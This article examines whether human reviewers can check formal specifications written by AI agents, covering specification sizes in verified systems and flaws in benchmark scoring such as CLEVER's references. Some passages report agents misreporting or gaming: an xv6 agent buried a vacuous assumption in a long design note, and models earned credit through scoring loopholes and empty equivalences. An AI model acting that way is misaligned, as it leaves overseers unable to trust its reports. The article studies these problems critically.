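Help from a model doesn't always improve people's work, though. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025), 16 students wrote one specification without ChatGPT and a second with it. The specifications were no more correct with ChatGPT, and students who trusted it less tended to write better ones. The study was small, used models from 2023 and 2024, and tested writing specifications rather than reviewing them. But it suggests that a reviewer who relies too much on a model's explanation could do worse than one who reads it sceptically.

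### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to have asked people to find planted errors in specifications written by language models, though one may exist. The closest studies test other skills. For example, *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) is about students using a model to help prove Dafny programs correct.

A good experiment would start with specifications that models wrote from ordinary requirements. Some of the faulty ones should contain models' own mistakes, such as the 191 that Agarwal and colleagues identified in Verus-SpecGym. Researchers could plant other errors so that the set included some specifications that are too weak, some that are too strong and some with rules nobody asked for. They would need to test the supposedly correct specifications thoroughly, because a reviewer who noticed a fault they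 had missed would be marked wrong.

The reviewers should include experienced users of Dafny or Lean as well as people who know the subject but not the notation. The researchers would assign them at random to one of four conditions:

- reading the requirement and the specification;
- also reading a back-translation;
- also seeing examples of outputs that the specification allows or forbids;
- having both kinds of help.

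Reviewers would have to explain each rejection, so that a lucky guess didn't count as finding the fault. The researchers would report separately the share of faulty specifications that reviewers rejected and the share of good ones they approved, along with the reviewers' confidence and the time they took. The researchers should also vary the share of specifications that are faulty, perhaps from one in two to one in twenty, to see whether reviewers become careless when faults are rare.

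The experiment would need about 90 independent judgments of faulty specifications in each condition to distinguish a detection rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent by the usual statistical standards. One person's judgments aren't independent, since someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss another, so it would be safer to collect twice as many. Thirty reviewers in each condition, each judging six faulty specifications mixed in with a larger number of good ones, would provide 180 such judgments.

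A laboratory experiment would still leave out experts working on their own systems. A company could study these experts by adding faults to specifications in its normal review queue, with the reviewers' general consent, and removing the faults before anyone used the specifications. The reviewers would have their usual knowledge, time and incentives. If they caught nine faults in ten without help, reading would be a strong last check for specifications of that kind and length. If they caught only half, the company would need tests or other checks that don't depend on a reader noticing what is missing.

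## Whether specifications stay smaller than the code

Reading a specification is a practical check only if there isn't too much to read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) illustrates the usual argument with an engineer who reviews a 25-line specification instead of auditing 5,000 lines of code from an agent, a ratio of 1 to 200. The specifications of real systems are usually much longer relative to their code, and some are as long as the code.

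### Measured sizes

The table shows the line counts that developers published for six verified systems. Language models did much of the work on the last two. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how Claude agents wrote a proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel that people had written earlier for teaching. In the security software from *The Prover Is the Judge*, agents wrote nearly all the code as well as the proofs.

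| System | What counts as the specification | Specification | Code | Proof | Specification as a share of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Description of every kernel operation | 4,900 | 8,700 | 165,000 | 56% |
| CompCert | Definitions of all the languages involved | 4,200 | 5,900 | 31,900 | 71% |
| IronFleet | Everything a reviewer must trust, for two systems | 1,400 | 5,114 | 39,253 | 27% |
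| Cedar | Lean model | 1,673 | 15,693 | 5,714 | 11% |
| xv6 | Definitions behind the general theorem about the kernel | 6,660 | 6,657 | About 1.6 million | 100% |
| Security software in SPARK | Not counted separately | – | 77,700 | 49,280 conditions to prove | – |

Several of these figures need explaining:

- The seL4 proof is often said to have 200,000 lines, but that total includes libraries and proofs that software generated.
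- CompCert's developers published percentages of a total of 42,000 lines in 2009, so its figures are approximate. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives a later total of 100,000 lines.
- Cedar's code includes a parser of 4,114 lines that has no Lean model. Without the parser, the model is about 14 percent of the code.
- The xv6 proof figure covers all the project's files in the proof language Rocq, including its specifications and about 331,000 lines that tools generated.
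- SPARK programmers write preconditions and postconditions in the same files as the code, and the count of 77,700 lines doesn't separate them.

microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) lists more examples from operating systems research. CertiKOS has 1,400 lines of specification for 6,500 lines of code, SeKVM has 1,700 for 3,800, and Ironclad has 3,500 for 7,000. One small system, which the blog leaves anonymous, has 600 lines of specification for only 500 lines of code.

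### Why the counts mislead

The ratio of specification length to code length depends on the languages they are written in. seL4's specification is 56 percent as long as its C code, but the two are in different languages. When the developers translated the C code into Isabelle, the language of the specification, it grew to 15,000 lines, which makes the specification a third as long as the code.

How large a specification is relative to its code depends even on the unit of measurement. Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area, has a full specification in Z. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) describes a working prototype that is about 30 percent longer than the specification in lines but more than twice as large in kilobytes.

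Some counts also include text that a reviewer can skip. According to *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), a verified part of Microsoft's Hyper-V had 7,700 words and symbols of annotation for 2,500 of C. Annotations usually include both the conditions that a reviewer must judge and hints for the prover, which can't make a specification wrong.

A low specification-to-code ratio can be a bad sign. microkerneldude uses sorting to show why proof-to-code ratios mean little, and the same example works for specifications. The faulty specification "the output is in order" is shorter than the correct one, so it gives a lower ratio for the same code. A faster and more complicated sorting algorithm also lowers the ratio, although the reviewer has as much to read as before.

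IronFleet's replicated service has a top-level specification of 85 lines, and its key-value store has one of 34. The developers considered both easy to inspect. But the 85-line specification did not cover duplicate requests, and one that ruled them out would probably have been longer.

A reviewer must trust more than those 119 lines. IronFleet's full count of 1,400 lines includes 591 about the interface to the operating system and 208 that define temporal logic. The guarantee that clients eventually get a reply also depends on assumptions about network delays, clock errors and available memory. Someone has to decide whether these assumptions hold on the network where the service will run.

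### Short theorems with long definitions

CompCert's main theorem fits on one line. Let S be a source program, C the compiled program and B any behaviour of S that doesn't involve an error. In simplified notation, the theorem is

compile(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

The symbol ⇓ means "can behave as". To find out what that means for the source program S, a reviewer has to read the 1,100-line definition of CompCert's version of C. For the compiled program C, the reviewer has to read the definition of PowerPC, where the missing limit on the size of a number went unnoticed. Both rely on further definitions of computer arithmetic and memory.

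A reviewer of CompCert's specification can skip the definitions of its intermediate languages. CompCert translates a program in 14 stages, and its developers proved that each stage preserves behaviour. Together, these proofs give a theorem that the compiled code behaves as the source program does, and this theorem doesn't refer to the intermediate languages. A mistake in the definition of an intermediate language might therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make the final theorem false.

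Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* points out that a formal definition of C is still very long, and that long definitions have mistakes just as long programs do. But the definition is much shorter than an ordinary compiler, and it describes C more generally.

One theorem from the xv6 project is easy to explain: if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. But the theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel running on a model of the hardware, so it depends on definitions of memory, disks, interrupts and power failures. The project's general theorem about the kernel depends on 795 definitions, which together are three lines longer than the kernel. That count leaves out the official model of the RISC-V processor, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug.

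Understanding exactly what the theorem means takes at least as much reading as the kernel itself. The proof is still useful, because the theorem covers every order in which the processors and devices could act, which nobody could check by reading 6,657 lines of code. Many of the definitions describe a computer, so other proofs about the same hardware could reuse them.

The most useful number for a reviewer is the length of all the definitions the theorem depends on, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich report. Few projects publish this number, although Yanahama and Sannai's tool can list such definitions for a Lean theorem.

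### Full specifications and single properties

A full specification tends to grow with the program. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, summarises a study of the seL4 kernel by Staples and colleagues (2013). They counted the lines of specification and code for each operation that programs can request from the kernel. Operations with more code had longer specifications. They also measured how much functionality the user manual described for each operation, but this had no significant relationship with either length. A short manual entry can therefore need a long specification. The study covers only one kernel, whose developers wrote the specification and the code to match.

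There is reason to expect the same elsewhere. Sorting has a short specification because one general rule describes the right output for every list, however complicated the algorithm is. A program that calculates income tax has no such rule. It consists mostly of rates, thresholds and exceptions, which a full specification must also include. File formats and user interfaces are similar, because every field has its own rules and every button does something different. Tokeneer, with its many separate rules about who may enter and when, seems to be closer to the tax program than to sorting.

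A single property can stay short however large the program becomes. lean-zip's guarantee that no data is lost would read the same for a compression program ten times as long. In the SPARK project, the agents proved that an SSH program of 3,800 lines and a messaging client of 15,000 lines never cause errors such as reading outside an array. Both programs were checked for the same property, which the rules of the language already define.

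These properties are short because they compare the program only with itself or with the rules of its language. They also leave out a lot. The SSH program had the proof but still derived the wrong encryption keys. Requiring more of a program gives the verifier more to check. A hash map (a structure for looking up stored values) in the same project has a full specification and needed 5,039 separate proofs for 1,800 lines of code. The messaging client needed 3,496 for 15,000 lines, about a twelfth as many per line. This comparison is rough because the two programs do very different work.

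Some short properties depend on much longer definitions. Cedar's rule that a satisfied "forbid" policy overrides every "permit" takes one sentence, but the part of the model that evaluates policies defines "satisfied". That part and the authorizer take up 897 lines. A reader who skips them learns that "forbid" overrides "permit", but not which requests a particular "forbid" policy covers. Disselkoen and colleagues regard their short properties as a complement to the model, not a replacement for it. This is probably the best arrangement for most reviewers, since they can start with the properties and consult the model when a term is unclear.

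### Why long specifications used to be expensive

Until recently, authors had a strong reason to keep specifications short. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. The result comes from 15,018 theorems, according to *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the research. The theorems came from seL4 and a public archive, and people guided all the proofs by hand, so the relationship may be different for automatic provers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) lists the growth of proofs among the reasons formal methods have had little practical impact.

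One response is to divide a system into modules. Suppose a specification has length S and the cost of the proof is proportional to S². If engineers can divide the system into k independent modules with equally long specifications, the total cost is proportional to

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

Ten modules would take a tenth as much effort to verify as one large system. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives this as a reason for the design of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small modules with simple specifications.

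The calculation understates the work of verifying modules, because somebody also has to prove that they work together. It also applies only to proving. Reviewers still have ten specifications with a total length of S to read, and microkerneldude expects the total to be longer in practice. They can divide these shorter pieces among themselves, but they have less to read overall only if a theorem about the whole system makes the separate specifications unnecessary.

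### What agents add to the reading

Agents make long proofs easier to produce, so long specifications are much less of a burden than they used to be. In the xv6 project, the specifications of individual functions take up 85,030 lines, nearly 13 times as many as the kernel itself. Some of this length is unavoidable because the proof deals with single machine instructions, but the agents also wrote far more than they needed to.

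The file system was the clearest case. The agents described every operation by its effect on the raw contents of the disk, so the specifications were very long, and a small change to the code could break them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the agents define files, directories and the tree they form, then write the specifications in those terms. The specifications became much simpler, and the agents could finish proofs they had previously failed to complete, so using agents to write proofs had not completely removed the disadvantage of complex specifications.

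A similar problem arose with power failures. Each system call (a request from a program to the kernel) needed its own argument that the disk would be consistent if the power failed partway through. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the agents prove once that the kernel's log moves the disk from one complete state to the next, so the other specifications no longer had to mention recovery.

Programmers can do the same in ordinary software with a class invariant, a condition that every routine working on a certain kind of data must preserve. The reviewer of a specification of 50 routines then reads the condition once, when it might otherwise be repeated in 50 preconditions and 50 postconditions. The reviewer should read it with particular care, because a mistake in it affects all 50 routines.

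A reader of the final xv6 theorem can skip most of the 85,030 lines for the same reason that a reader of CompCert's theorem can skip the intermediate languages. The function specifications are only steps in the proof, and the proof fails if two of them conflict. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore checked them less carefully than the theorem.

Skipping them can leave bugs undetected, though, because a theorem about the whole system covers only the behaviour it describes. While specifying the system calls, Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed that a request to kill process number 0 marked an unused slot as killed, so the next process to receive that slot would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal safety rules, so someone who read only a theorem about those rules would not have found it. The theorem about "echo hello world" has a different gap, because a system that never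 prints anything also satisfies it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled that out by running the kernel and looking at the output.

Agents can also bury an important fact in text that nobody reads. At one point, xv6's theorem about surviving a power failure was vacuous, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a design document, in a long list of mostly irrelevant details. Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read the whole document, and learned of the problem only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. The project has 165,505 lines of such notes, about 25 times the length of the kernel.

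## Whether tests, mutants and reference specifications measure intent

Agents can write more specifications than people can read, so researchers and developers often score them automatically. No score can use the intent directly, so each compares the specification with a stand-in for the intent, and the stand-in can be wrong.

| Check | Stand-in for intent | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
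|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting recorded outputs | The tests | The specification disagrees with that test | It agrees with the tests tried |
| Rejecting altered outputs or programs | The assumption that the altered versions are wrong | The specification allows that version, which may be acceptable | It rejects the versions tried |
| Equivalence to a reference specification | The reference | A case where the two differ shows a disagreement, but a failed proof may show only that the prover gave up | The two agree on every input, including any mistakes they share |
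| Proof coverage | The program | The proof doesn't depend on some part of the program or specification | The proof uses every part |

As with any proof of equivalence, a match with a reference helps only if the reference is right.

### Two ways to score against a reference

CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems, is scored more strictly than the other main Lean benchmark. In *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model must write a specification from a plain-language requirement and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. The model then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. Thakur and colleagues chose proofs over tests because tests cover only some cases. People wrote the references, spending about 25 minutes on each and another 15 reviewing one another's work. In the original experiments, no model completed both stages for more than one problem.

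Thakur and colleagues also tried to write references that a model couldn't simply copy into its program. Problem 72 asks whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. Let r mean that the program answers "true", p that the list reads the same both ways, and s that its sum is small enough. The obvious specification is

r ⟺ (p ∧ s)

A model could turn this straight into code, so they recommended a version made of separate implications:

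(r ⟹ p) ∧ (r ⟹ s) ∧ (¬p ⟹ ¬r) ∧ (¬s ⟹ ¬r)

The last two conditions restate the first two. No condition requires the answer "true", so a program that always answers "false" meets the specification. The benchmark's creators were trying to protect it, but they replaced a correct specification with one that was too weak.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) relies less on proof. Its evaluator first asks a language model to prove that the new specification and the reference agree. If that fails, it compares them on tests. A counterexample shows that they differ, but if the specification passes the tests, the evaluator reports only that the relationship "might hold". For example, a routine that removes the element at position k requires k to be less than the array's length. If a model's precondition requires k to be less than the length minus one, a test that removes the last element exposes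 the difference.

VERINA's scoring can give credit when a proof is too hard to find, but it still depends on the reference specification. Feng and colleagues found 16 defective references, even though at least two of the benchmark's creators had reviewed each entry and every reference had passed its tests. Those tests included a median of 12 cases per entry that the reference was supposed to reject.

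### The audit of CLEVER

Half of CLEVER's reference specifications are arguably wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave all 161 problems to three agent systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each system wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it couldn't, it had to say whether it had failed to find a proof, one of the specifications was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the requirement. It had to support any claim of an error or a second reading with an argument or counterexample.

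Sosso and colleagues combined the results of Claude's runs, the strongest of the three, into one verdict for each problem:

| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| Reference arguably wrong | 80 |
| Reference relies on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| Reference sound, and Claude proved a specification equivalent | 65 |
| Reference sound, but Claude's specifications followed another valid reading | 13 |
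| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

Some references described the wrong task. One for finding a median used the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers when the list had an even length. Another required a routine to decrypt a message instead of encrypting it. But 48 of the 80 had mistakes in their use of Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For a routine that computes a remainder after division by p, the reference was in effect "p is positive and the result is right", which no result can satisfy if p is 0. It should have been "if p is positive, the result is right". Another 12 references had missing brackets, and one of these required a sum to be both odd and even as a result.

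There is good evidence for most of these verdicts. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose results didn't affect the combined verdicts, attributed the fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding, although they were given an argument for each error rather than judging the references blind. The line between an error and an unusual reading is also uncertain. One reference, for a routine that swaps capital and small letters, requires each output letter to have the opposite case but doesn't require it to be the same letter. Sosso and colleagues count this among the 80, yet elsewhere call it a defensible reading.

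Trying to write a verified program would have exposed only about half of these faults. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 faulty entries. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 whose faults clearly weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64.

### What random testing had missed

Before the audit, Feng and colleagues had reported problems with 18 CLEVER entries after random testing. Matching the two lists by problem number gives this comparison:

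| Audit's verdict on the 18 entries | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reference wrong | 14 |
| Reference follows one of several valid readings | 2 |
| No fault in the reference | 2 |

One of the last two had a different kind of error, a faulty program. The other is a real disagreement, because Feng and colleagues considered its postcondition too weak.

The audit found 66 faulty references that testing had not flagged, partly because the tests used only the benchmark's own example inputs. A reference that is wrong for an empty string or the number 0 will pass if no example includes that input. An attempt to prove two specifications equivalent has to cover every input, so it is much more likely to run into such a case.

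Testing also missed many references that were too weak, the fault it is best suited to finding. Feng and colleagues had flagged only three of the 17 references whose faults clearly weakened them. They had not flagged problem 72 either, and it isn't clear why, since changing a correct "true" to "false" should have exposed it.

The audit upheld two entries that testing had flagged. In both, the reference specification let a program return a list in any order, which counts as a fault under tests that accept only one output.

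Testing is far cheaper, however. Feng and colleagues tested both CLEVER and VERINA within a day on one laptop, without a language model. In the audit, a typical proof attempt by Claude cost $1.17, and each problem needed several. The audit can also miss an error that both specifications share. Claude proved its specification equivalent to the one that relied on a faulty helper function because its own used the same function. Sosso and colleagues noticed this only by inspecting the results by hand.

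### Why good specifications fail the equivalence test

Equivalence to the reference turned out to be a poor measure of how good the agents' specifications were. These figures count a problem if any of a system's runs succeeded:

| System | Specification judged valid | Specification proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
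| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

The figures for valid specifications are probably a little high because each system judged its own work. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results, but the benchmark's creators confirmed only the verdicts on the references. Some of Claude's specifications also turned out to be faulty when it tried to write programs for them. But such errors can't explain a gap this large.

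Most of it comes from the faulty references. A correct specification can't be equivalent to an incorrect one, so a model can get credit on those problems only by making the same mistake as the reference or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. GPT-5.4 reproduced a reference's mistake twice, and Kimi did so once.

Ambiguous requirements cause more failures. One problem is to find a root of a polynomial, a value at which it equals 0. Claude's specifications required an exact root, while the reference accepted an approximate one, although the requirement didn't mention approximation. Sosso and colleagues tried to get around such differences by having Claude write up to four specifications for each unsolved problem, one for each reasonable reading. It wrote 290 for 105 problems, and only 15 matched the reference. Guidelines and examples raised the number of valid specifications in a single run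 from 147 to 157, but the number that earned credit fell from 59 to 56.

CLEVER's scoring can also accept two specifications that have nothing in common. Let P(f, x) mean that program f meets the first specification on input x, and Q(f, x) that it meets the second. The model has to prove that, for every program f,

(P(f, x) for every x) ⟺ (Q(f, x) for every x)

Suppose P requires a sorting program's output to be in order and equal to its input, and Q requires the output to be longer than itself. No program meets either specification on every input, so "a program meets P if and only if it meets Q" is true of every program, because both sides are false. Claude proved two such empty equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications on each input separately, or requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it.

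How capable a model appears depends on how it is scored. Claude completed 59 of the 161 problems when it had to match the references at both stages. When it only had to prove a program correct against a specification that it had written and judged valid itself, it completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems. Two of the four infeasible problems would have required proofs of open mathematical conjectures.

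### How many accepted specifications fail stricter checks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied several checks to the same specifications in *VerusEval*. They had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust programs, using four methods, and kept the 7,081 results that Verus accepted and that contained the required routine. They then checked whether each specification restricted the program at all, whether it gave the right verdict on a set of tests, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

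Only 42.3 percent of the accepted specifications passed all three checks, 53.5 percent failed at least one, and the rest had incomplete checks. Over half of the failures rest only on a failed attempt to prove equivalence, which doesn't establish a difference. A test or a proof demonstrated a fault in about 24 percent of the accepted specifications, and another 29 percent were in doubt.

One specification with a real fault was for a routine that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the routine could return [9] and still meet the specification.

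Passing the tests was weak evidence of equivalence. Of the 4,749 specifications that passed every test, Verus proved 63.2 percent equivalent to their references. To find out what the tests were missing, Wang and colleagues took specifications that were equivalent to their references and changed each in a known direction:

| Change | Specifications | Exposed by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | 394 | 391 |
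| Precondition excludes fewer inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition allows more outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition allows fewer outputs | 72 | 0 |

The last row reflects the same limitation as LeetProof's tests. The only correct outputs available came from the reference program, and Wang and colleagues kept a stricter postcondition only if its accompanying program still satisfied it. If the two programs give the same outputs, the tests can't detect the change.

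When a specification and its reference differ, the reference may be wrong. Of the specifications that failed the comparison, Verus proved 42.5 percent to be at least as strong as their references. In one case, all 11 accepted specifications for finding the smallest number in an array required the result to be in the array, but the reference didn't. After Wang and colleagues added that condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it. They selected 61 other suspicious references and judged 36 of them probably defective. That isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark, because they chose the references most likely to be wrong.

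### Scores for preconditions and postconditions

An author can't tell from a single score what to fix in a specification. One specification for a Java routine that swaps the case of a letter required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". Its precondition also ruled out "+", which the routine handles correctly. Fixing this specification means strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the precondition and postcondition two scores each, one for accepting what it should and one for rejecting what it should.

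For each test, Spec-Harness fixes the input and output and runs the verifier on two proof attempts, one that the specification accepts the pair and one that it rejects the pair. If neither succeeds, the test doesn't count. This avoids a weakness of Lahiri's method, which treats a failed proof of acceptance as a rejection.

Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that two older tools and six language models had written and a Java verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition. Only 35.6 percent had postconditions that accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

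The most misleading results came from Houdini, one of the older tools, which proposes conditions from templates and deletes any that the verifier disproves. It had the highest rate of verified specifications, 94 percent on one benchmark, but only 2 percent of its attempts there met the three-quarters standard. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. Among its verified specifications with a postcondition, 90.7 percent had a precondition that excluded every valid input tested.

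Most of the language models in that comparison were old, but newer ones had the same problem. The coding agent Codex, using GPT-6.1 Sol, produced verified specifications for 88 percent of the tasks on one benchmark and 74 percent on another, but its specifications reached the standard for only 60 and 25 percent. When Codex could see its scores while it worked, the latter figures rose to 75 and 41 percent on tests it hadn't seen. Claude Code and VeriAct, an agent that Misu and colleagues built for the purpose, also improved, but by less.

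These gains show that agents can learn something from the scores beyond the answers to particular tests, but not that the specifications came closer to anyone's intent. Misu and colleagues ran the existing program to get all the outputs they treated as correct, and removed names that might reveal its purpose. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug will score well. VerusEval's tests have a similar limitation. They depend on the same reference program and reference specification as its other comparison, so agreement between the two checks isn't independent evidence that a specification is right.

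### How well scores match human judgment

Two doctoral students with extensive Java experience rated 100 of the verified specifications without seeing their scores. Spec-Harness's combined score for postconditions agreed with the students' overall judgment on 67 of them. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, so a developer should look at the separate scores too.

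An older score counts how many mutants of the program fail verification. On the 55 specifications for which it was available, it matched the students' ratings of completeness better than Spec-Harness did, with a correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.45. But the postcondition had ruled out what the mutant did in only 27 percent of the failures the score counted. Another 32 percent happened because the verifier ran out of time. The score was useful for ranking specifications, but an author who tried to raise it could make proofs slower instead of improving the specification.

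Proof coverage needs neither tests nor a reference. ProofPulse, a tool described by Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, examines which lines of a Dafny program and which conditions the verifier used in its proof. If the proof of the postcondition doesn't depend on a line, the postcondition probably leaves some of the program's behaviour open. Silva and colleagues compared the tool's verdicts with human labels for a collection of 252 programs written by language models. For postconditions, the more accurate version of the tool gave these results:

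| Human label | ProofPulse found no weakness | ProofPulse reported a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 184 | 0 |
| Not strong | 21 | 13 |

Every warning the tool gave was right, so developers have good reason to take one seriously. But it missed 21 of the 34 postconditions that people hadn't labelled strong. Of the postconditions it passed, 90 percent were strong, only slightly more than the 84 percent that were strong overall.

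The misses occur because proof coverage measures how much of the code a proof uses. If the postcondition of a routine that computes a cylinder's volume requires only that the result isn't negative, the proof may use every line of the calculation, even though a routine that always returned 0 would also satisfy the postcondition. The true number of misses may be higher than 21, because people also overlook weak postconditions. ProofPulse passed all 184 postconditions that people had labelled strong, so it missed any weak ones among them.
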